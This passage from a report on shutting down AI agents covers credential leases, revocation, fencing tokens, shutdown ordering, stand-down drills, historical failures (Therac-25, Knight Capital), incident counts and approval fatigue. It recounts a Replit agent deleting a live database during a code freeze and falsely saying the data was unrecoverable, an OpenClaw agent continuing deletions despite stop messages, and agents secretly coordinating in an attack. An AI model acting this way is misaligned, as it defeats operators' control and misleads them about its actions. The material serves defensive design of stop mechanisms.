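The shop can instead make the credential a lease, a permission that lapses after a short time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) set out the idea for computers sharing files. With a 60-second lease, the shop stops the helper by refusing the next renewal, and no message has to reach the helper. The helper can make at most 120 more calls, worth $1,200, before the lease lapses.

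The drawback is that a broken connection has the same effect as a deliberate stop. Suppose the helper tries to renew each 60-second lease halfway through, and the connection to the renewal service fails for five minutes. The lease has between 30 and 60 seconds left when the connection fails, so the helper is idle for 240 to 270 seconds, although nobody wanted it to stop.

| Lifetime of the credential | Most calls after a stop | Legitimate calls held up by a five-minute outage |
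|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 480 to 540 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 580 to 590 |

If 50 helpers depend on the same renewal service, the 60-second lease delays at least 24,000 calls. This hardly matters for vouchers, since customers can wait five minutes. It might matter a great deal for software that passes on hospital alarms, where a ten-minute lease could be better even though it allows ten times as many calls after a stop. The Metropolitan Railway took the cautious approach of telling drivers to treat silence as danger, which delayed trains.

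The figures also depend on the clocks agreeing. If the voucher service's clock is 30 seconds behind, a 60-second lease lasts 90 seconds there, and 180 calls get through.

A lease on the main agent achieves little if its helpers hold longer ones. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky therefore wants every delegated task to inherit the limits of the credential it came from. Tallam gives a more exact rule in his architecture, under which an agent may do only what every member of the chain above it has unexpired permission to do. When the main agent's permission to issue vouchers lapses, every helper below it loses that permission too. This requires checking the whole chain, but Tallam notes that existing systems usually check only the latest caller.

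### When the revocation check gets no answer

Websites have had this problem for decades. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. If a thief steals the site's private key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires, and browsers used to check with the issuer for a revocation while connecting. Often they got no response, because the issuer's server was down or because a hotel's Wi-Fi blocked everything until the guest had logged in. Many browsers then accepted the certificate anyway, which is called failing open.

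Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) why failing open made the revocation check nearly worthless against an attacker. Someone who can impersonate a website on a network can usually block the check there too. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Failing closed would have been safer against attackers, but then a fault at one issuer would have made every site using its certificates unreachable.

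Browser makers have mostly stopped querying revocation servers during the connection. Chrome stopped doing so by default and began downloading a short list of revoked certificates chosen by Google, which the Chromium project describes as mainly a tool for emergencies. A revoked certificate that is not on the list may still work. In 2025, Firefox began downloading a compressed record of revocations across the public web and checking it on the user's own computer, a method Mozilla calls CRLite. An attacker can no longer defeat the check by blocking a single query, but a browser that has missed recent downloads will still trust a certificate revoked since its last update.

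The industry is also moving towards leases. In April 2025 browser makers and issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked in August 2025, and has begun to offer certificates that last about six days and carry no revocation information. Six days is long by the shop's standards, but a certificate expires without any service having to answer a query, so a thief cannot prevent it by blocking the answer.

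### Refusing requests from before the stop

Expiry does not help if only the program holding the lease checks for it. Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016) describes a program that confirms its lease is valid, freezes for longer than the lease lasts, and then sends its request without checking again. Fencing addresses this by giving each new lease a higher number than the last. The program attaches the number to every request, and the receiving service refuses any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen.

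If the voucher run is numbered 41, the shop can carry out the manager's stop order by raising the number to 42. A request numbered 41 that leaves a forgotten queue at 16:30 will then fail, no matter how slow the queue is or how wrong the clocks are.

The method is harder to use for a stop. In Kleppmann's setting, the service receives the higher number when the next leaseholder starts work. After a stop there is no next leaseholder, so the shop has to send number 42 to every service itself, and any service it can't reach will go on accepting 41. Each service also has to store the number and check later requests against it, which another company's service may not be able to do.

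### Cutting the links

Cutting network links works even on software that does not respond to any message. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports August 2026 advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to break the connection between agents and the computers running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. Tomašev and colleagues would prepare for this by keeping agents off the open internet and giving them outside data only through controlled gateways, which leaves far fewer links to cut.

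If the shop cuts its connection to the courier at 14:00, this does not undo anything already sent, including the 300 courier bookings. The shop also can no longer use that connection to cancel the bookings or see how many vans have left. The cut may even take down services unrelated to the recall.

### The order of a shutdown

A sudden halt can do more damage than letting an operation finish. Suppose the agent replaces a customer's order by cancelling the original and then creating a new one. The customer has an order before the exchange starts and after it is complete. If the halt falls between the two steps, the customer has no order, and the shop's system will not send a machine.

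Regulators of physical systems have long allowed time for an orderly stop. Perez notes that when a US court halts a dangerous workplace, the law lets operations end "in a safe and orderly manner". When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

A halt can also fail later if something that keeps the system stopped is itself shut down. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

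For the shop, a sensible order would be:

1. Block new tasks and new helpers, and switch off any program that restarts crashed processes, since it may treat the stop as a crash.
2. Let half-finished exchanges reach a safe point or undo them, within a fixed time and with a credential that permits nothing else.
3. Refuse all other lease renewals, revoke the credentials and raise the version number.
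4. Remove what is left in the queues and the schedule.
5. Cancel requests that other companies have accepted but not yet carried out.
6. Cut any links that are still a danger.

Several of these steps fail if the shop does them out of order. If it empties the queue while helpers are still working, they refill it. If it revokes every credential first, the clean-up program cannot finish or undo the exchanges.

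An orderly shutdown gives the agent more time to act, though, and at two calls a second it can make 120 calls in an extra minute. If a thief controls the agent, the shop should revoke all access at once and repair the broken exchanges by hand. The choice depends on whether letting the agent run or leaving exchanges half-finished would do more harm, and someone needs to have considered this before 14:00.

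### Testing a distributed stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. It recommends that agents pass the drill before they get access to real systems, and that they be tested as a team. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Testing each agent alone would not have shown what they could do together.

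Tsipursky describes a drill in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending supplier notification and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Somebody then checks, without relying on the agent's own screen, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded these events. Tsipursky reports no results from such a drill, and CIOL found no independent measurements of OpenAI's system, so how well large deployments would do is largely unknown.

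A lack of activity after a stop is weak evidence that the stop worked, because there may have been no work due. If the queue retries failed requests every hour and a job runs at 02:00, seeing no activity for five minutes at 14:05 proves almost nothing. The observers have to wait longer than the longest delay in the system, or move the test clocks forward. They should also try to use the old credential and send a request with the old version number, since a refusal shows that the block is working.

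The best evidence that a stop worked is a record of what happened to every task, taken from the services that received the requests. If the drill began with 500 simulated vouchers, the voucher service might show 212 issued before the stop, 3 accepted before it but issued afterwards, and 285 refused or cancelled. If the records add up to only 480, 20 vouchers are unaccounted for. Eurasia Review argues that when such evidence is missing, an organisation should treat control as "unverified" and reduce the system's permissions until it knows more.

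Drills should report the slowest stop as well as the average. If 19 of 20 stops take 20 seconds and one takes 50 minutes, the average is under three minutes, which would falsely reassure a manager. Eurasia Review also recommends repeating the assessment whenever the organisation adds a tool, changes the model or alters who can delegate to whom. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS asks companies how long it would take to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when they last did it for real rather than on paper.

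The courier's 300 bookings are the hardest part to test. The shop's log can show that it sent 300 cancellations, but the shop needs the courier's records to confirm that no van will come.

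## Accidents and incidents in which a stop failed

Few organisations have published results from shutdown drills, so the best evidence of how stops behave in ordinary use comes from accidents. Four cases are documented well enough to compare what people ordered, what the system reported and what it did. Investigators who had documents and testimony described the first two, which involved a radiation machine and a stock-trading system. The other two involve AI agents, and much of what is known about them comes from the users' posts.

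### The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation, and eleven of the machines went into use in the US and Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

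The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam could reach the patient at close to full strength.

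An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL did not keep all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

When the software detected a fault, it could halt the treatment in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could continue by pressing the P key, up to five times. Faults were so common that operators stopped worrying about them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

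In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, set up an electron treatment of 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly corrected it to "e", and saw the message "beam ready". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it missed corrections made during most of that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

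When the operator turned the beam on, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. Leveson and Turner report that the display showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 requested, so the operator pressed P to continue. The reading was far too low because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads to a spot about a centimetre across. The patient was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P, but the operator could not see or hear this because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died of complications from the overdose five months later.

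The pause cut off the beam about 0.3 seconds after it came on, too late to prevent the harm. It then let the operator resume treatment, which repeated a dose that the machine had failed to measure. Three weeks later, a second patient at the same hospital received a fatal overdose in a single exposure, so even a pause that nobody could resume would have come too late.

An operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had trusted the same display in July 1985, when it showed "no dose" after each of five attempts to treat a patient. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL kept the pause and reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

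#### A check that the program sometimes skipped

The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 is the closest of the six to a bypass in the strict sense. The program was supposed to check the position of the turntable before turning on the beam, unless a counter was at zero, which meant that no check was needed. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, which could not go above 255. On every 256th pass the counter therefore returned to zero, and the program skipped the check.

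The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The beam came on while the turntable was in the position for aligning the patient, which had no sensor to measure the beam. The console showed no dose and the machine paused, so the operator pressed P to proceed. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor is that the system must always invoke it. This system violated that condition on one pass in 256. Similar machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. Testing was unlikely to catch a fault that occurred only if someone pressed a button at one particular instant.

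The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but it also had protective circuits separate from the software. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever new students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The students were triggering the error by correcting their entries in unusual ways, but it was only a nuisance because the circuits kept the beam off.

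AECL eventually gave the Therac-25 a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. It also added a hardware interlock on the turntable and made every dose-related fault suspend the treatment. A hardware backup protects against software errors only if it doesn't depend on the same software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson notes that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

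The software explanations for the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident are well supported. Nobody knows which error, if any, caused the other three accidents. Leveson and Turner do not blame the software alone, because AECL had no working procedure for following up reports of injuries and placed too much confidence in its own risk estimates.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in the country's listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its automated order router sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million.

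The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work, and a counter stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

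In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so on 1 August the setting activated that old function on the eighth server. The function could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, and the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

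Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had a net $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in some stocks and a net $3.15 billion of short sales in others.

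Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff tried to find and repair the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. The SEC's order does not describe anyone giving the router a stop command that failed.

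This was not a silent bypass, because nobody at Knight was looking at a screen that showed the system as stopped. Knight had no gate to block orders between the router and the market, and it had not decided in advance who should close such a gate and when. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would almost certainly have caught the problem, since 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. Knight did check order prices, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

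The router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have made customers wait. A firm therefore has reason to decide beforehand when to disconnect, so that engineers do not have to weigh the disruption for the first time during a crisis. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement case under its market access rule. Some trading rules now require a kill function.

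### Two AI agents that received the stop as text

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. During the freeze the agent deleted data from the live database. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also ignored a written instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

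The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback function had worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable", so the deletion is well established. The evidence for the freeze and the written instruction comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Masad also acknowledged the complaint about the freeze. According to NDTV, Lemkin also alleged that the agent had created fake data and reports.

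The reason for the deletion is less certain. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match what happened inside the software. The same agent had just been wrong about the rollback, a claim Lemkin could check. Masad promised an investigation.

The agent could reach the live database while it was doing development work. Whatever the model's reason for making the change, nothing outside the model blocked it, so the freeze worked only as long as the model followed it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which removes that access instead of telling the agent not to use it. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. That mode will be reliable only if the software withholds the tools that make changes, because an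 instruction to plan would have the same weakness as the freeze.

#### Three messages in three minutes

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps. Yue told the agent to suggest which e-mails in an inbox to archive or delete, but not to act without permission. TechBriefly (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then connected the agent to a much larger, real one.

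Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation of what went wrong. The real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, a routine process in which the agent's own software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait for permission existed only in that conversation, and compaction removed it.

A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old mail in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and ran to the Mac mini it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue as saying that the agent stopped only after Yue had killed all the processes on that machine.

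OpenClaw had an abort function, which users triggered by sending certain words as the entire message. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the project had previously tested this function with single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". None of Yue's messages was just one of these words, so they probably went to the model as ordinary text. If so, sending only "stop" might have worked, although "STOP OPENCLAW" did not.

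Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases and began accepting punctuation after a phrase. OpenClaw's documentation now lists all three of Yue's commands. A message still has to match a phrase exactly, presumably so that an ordinary sentence containing "stop" doesn't end a run. Someone who types "stop deleting my mail" would therefore still rely on the model to obey. A stop button that always ends the run would be easier to use in a hurry than a list of accepted phrases.

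The accounts also differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted e-mails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written summary, refers to hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete e-mails, and it relies on a single press article. The screenshot shows the messages and commands, but the explanation involving compaction comes from Yue's own account.

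Yue could see that the stop had failed, which limited the harm. The agent's commands kept appearing on the phone after the messages were sent, so Yue went to the computer. If the app had replied "stopped" at 6:01 while the deletions continued, Yue would have had no reason to run there. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on how the model responded. Similarly, killing Joshi's program outright ended the command it was running.

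The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The promise is no more reliable than the original instruction, because it is also text in a conversation that the software may shorten.

### Thirteen bug reports

Most failures of a stop never reach a newspaper or a regulator, but some appear on public bug trackers, where users and developers report software faults. Khan first collected 11 reports in which a framework's pause or resume function had clearly failed. A wider search across all six tested frameworks returned 130 candidates. After reading the full discussions, Khan added only two of these, both about cancellation, and set aside 24 others as related but less direct.

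| Failure | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in parallel branches | 5 | A step with two open questions runs again after the user has answered only one |
| Repetition after a pause | 6 | A resumed run starts again from the beginning |
| Cancellation | 2 | A workflow's code runs to completion after the user has cancelled it |

The thirteen reports come from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, and show that users met some of the same failures that Khan produced in the laboratory. A user independently filed one of the cancellation reports, which describes the same fault that Khan found when testing LlamaIndex.

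None of the thirteen reports describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. The five on parallel branches concern how the software matches answers to open questions, and they confirm that LangGraph lacked a general barrier across branches. Khan therefore does not claim that users have seen an action go ahead during a pause, and relies on the laboratory runs for evidence that this happens.

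Khan suggests that operators may never learn that the effect came before the approval, or may blame the tool that carried it out. If a resumed run pays a refund twice, the customer's bank statement shows both payments, but if the refund goes out once, a few seconds before the manager approves it, the statement looks normal.

Suppose 100 refunds go out before the manager reviews them, and the manager then approves 95. Those 95 cause no complaints, because the customers received money the manager meant to send. Only the five rejected refunds leave a mismatch, and the manager will see it only if somebody compares the approval record with the payment company's. Even then, the manager would see five unexplained payments, although the fault affected all 100 refunds.

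Rarity could also explain the lack of reports, since models in the tau-bench tests mostly made changes one at a time. The bug trackers can't show which explanation is right. They also over-represent the framework with the most users and the busiest tracker, and nobody knows how many pauses worked correctly over the same period. Khan therefore treats the count of thirteen as a minimum and does not calculate a rate.

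### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented accident is enough to show that a failure is possible. In February 1986 AECL sent the Yakima hospital two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have burned a patient. Two months later Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, repeated the sequence of keystrokes with the operator and learned to produce the malfunction at will. AECL could not reproduce it at first because its engineer typed too slowly.

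A case can also show which repair would have helped, especially when a similar system survived the same fault. The Therac-25 and the Therac-20 contained the same error, but only the Therac-20 had the protective circuits, which makes comparing them unusually informative. The Replit and OpenClaw cases have no similar comparison. They show that a written instruction can fail, but not how often agents obey one.

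Estimating how often stops fail requires knowing how many times people used them. The Tyler hospital treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 without an accident, then had two in three weeks. Those figures would not predict the rate at another hospital, because the fault depended on how quickly the operator typed.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Knight's orders moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so the firm could hardly have kept the accident quiet. Yue's post drew attention partly because Yue's job was to make AI systems follow instructions. Newspapers are unlikely to report that an employee's agent sent one unwanted e-mail after a cancellation. Even a large coded set of AI incidents can include only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

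Even deaths and serious injuries can go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Silent bypasses are even harder to count, because the operator sees a normal screen and has nothing to report.

The first Yakima injury shows how this delays a repair. After a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff looking for a cause even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the marks. They did not suspect the machine because AECL had told them that recent changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer. AECL also said that it apparently knew of no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton overdose months earlier. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown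 and kept using the machine, which overdosed another patient 13 months after the first injury.

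## Counts and surveys: how often stops are missing, disabled or approved without thought

A count of AI incidents, surveys of factory machines and usage figures from AI coding tools are a better guide than accident reports to how common failed stops are. Few of the failures they record resemble the bypasses Khan tested. Usually there was no stop, somebody had switched it off, or somebody had approved a request without reading it.

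### Perez's count of AI incidents

Perez checked the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, for what had stopped each system. In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, both models read a summary and up to eight reports, mostly from the press. Without seeing each other's answers, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

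AI was incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually decided to stop it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Only 32 systems had what most people would call a kill switch, a technical cut-off that worked in real time.

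Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, but that rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a fatal crash counts as a stop, while a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol days after one hit a child does not.

Perez also asked what had been missing. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, either because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to order one or because the technology did not exist. The models found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. The two halves of this table sort the same 632 incidents in different ways:

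| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
| Produces an output but does not act on a goal | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

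Overall, authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Technology was missing more often than authority in cases of physical harm and in systems that act by themselves. The shop's refund agent belongs in the last row, but most of the 30 cases of missing technology there involve vehicles and robots. Only six involve software agents, too few to say much about agents that handle refunds.

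#### How far the count can be trusted

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second.

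Perez settled the models' disagreements personally or by fixed rules. Perez registered these rules after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying them to the whole set. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, 5 needed changing.

These problems don't change the 80% figure much. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. Deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall share to about 86%.

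The split between law and technology is more fragile. One coding rule automatically classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez tested a narrower change, affecting 78 cases, which lowered the share to 68%. Perez defends the rule by arguing that deepfake victims mainly lack a right to have the material removed across borders. But Perez concedes that a reader could reasonably class many of these cases as technical, since no software can reliably screen out such content in advance.

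The larger problem is that the database, like the accident reports, isn't a representative sample, and it is especially likely to be missing stops that prevented harm. Reports of harm may also leave out the stop. An article about a harmful chatbot, for example, might not mention when the company switched it off.

A shop therefore cannot use the count to estimate how likely its stop button is to work. The count does show that in most publicly reported AI harms, the system kept running or the harm continued to its end. It does not explain why nobody used the available stop in 340 cases, because the coders did not record motives. Researchers who study factory machines have asked people about their motives directly.

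### Disabled guards on factory machines

Presses, lathes and milling machines have guards to keep hands away from moving parts. Many have an interlock, which stops the machine when somebody opens the guard and keeps it stopped until the guard is closed. Accident investigators in Germany kept finding that workers had disabled these devices. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to find out how often this happened and why.

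*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that about 37% of protective devices were disabled, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are experts' impressions, and nobody counted the devices. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third, perhaps because they knew the machines better or because the answer reflected on their own work.

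Inspectors also examined 202 cases in metalworking plants. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later, according to the full report from the accident insurers' federation now called DGUV. When asked what they gained from disabling a device, about a quarter of the operators mentioned faster work and higher output, and a similar share said they could see the work better. More than 9% said that the job required it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the machines where somebody had disabled a device for set-up or automatic running, the work could not be done safely with the device active.

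People often disabled a guard for one task and then left it that way. In more than two thirds of these cases, the guard was still disabled when the machine returned to automatic running, although restoring it would have been quick in 90% of cases. About 5% of operators did not know that a device on their machine was disabled. For them the bypass was silent, and they worked as though the guard would protect them.

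Operators also rated the hazard lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Companies tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the cases. Inspectors filled in a form only when they spotted a disabled device or somebody told them about one, so the 202 cases over-represent visible tampering and perhaps companies where people talk openly about it. The cases are therefore better evidence of why people disable guards than of how many people do.

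#### A newer survey

The German insurers ran another survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest.

The 37% figure refers to protective devices and the 27.2% figure to machines, which may have several devices each, so the drop between them isn't necessarily progress. (Even a DGUV press notice misstated the older figure as 37% of machines.) The older study also covered metalworking, and the newer figure for wood and metal processing is 39.6% of machines. That figure includes any machine with at least one disabled device, so the share of disabled devices may have fallen, but we can't tell from these two surveys. Among respondents, 57.3% thought the practice had become less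 common over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

The reasons had changed little. When asked which tasks most often led people to disable a safeguard, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. All of these tasks require the worker to see or reach what the guard covers.

The type of safeguard also mattered. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something crosses a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding light barriers less of a hindrance. Light barriers may also be harder to disable, so the comparison supports DGUV's explanation but doesn't prove it.

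Just over half the respondents recalled a case in which a manager knew a safeguard had been disabled. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9%. Tolerance probably encourages the practice, but bad machine design could also explain both the disabled safeguards and the managers' tolerance of them.

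Disabling safeguards seems to be common outside Germany too. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a Canadian study, cites a Swiss survey of 300 companies that found disabled devices in half of them. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that British managers and workers told researchers that disabling interlocks on computer-controlled machines was the norm, though HSE warns that this study was small and may not generalise.

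### Approval prompts in coding tools

Programmers now face a similar interruption dozens or hundreds of times a day. Coding agents write software and run commands on the programmer's computer, and many ask for permission before each command that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

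A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a programmer who reads every one will still approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder does.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

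Experienced users switch prompts off more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise a reliable tool, but it relies more on the cancel function, and in Khan's tests of other software a running tool often finished despite being cancelled.

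*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that learns from a user's clicks could therefore wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as real permission.

#### What repetition does to attention

To measure attention, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through, the software changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

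About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't track changes in any one person's attention. Still, the difference is consistent with older research on security warnings, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises as showing that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs.

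The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting a live customer database might do better. But even early on, before the testers had much time to get tired, five out of six missed a plainly dangerous command.

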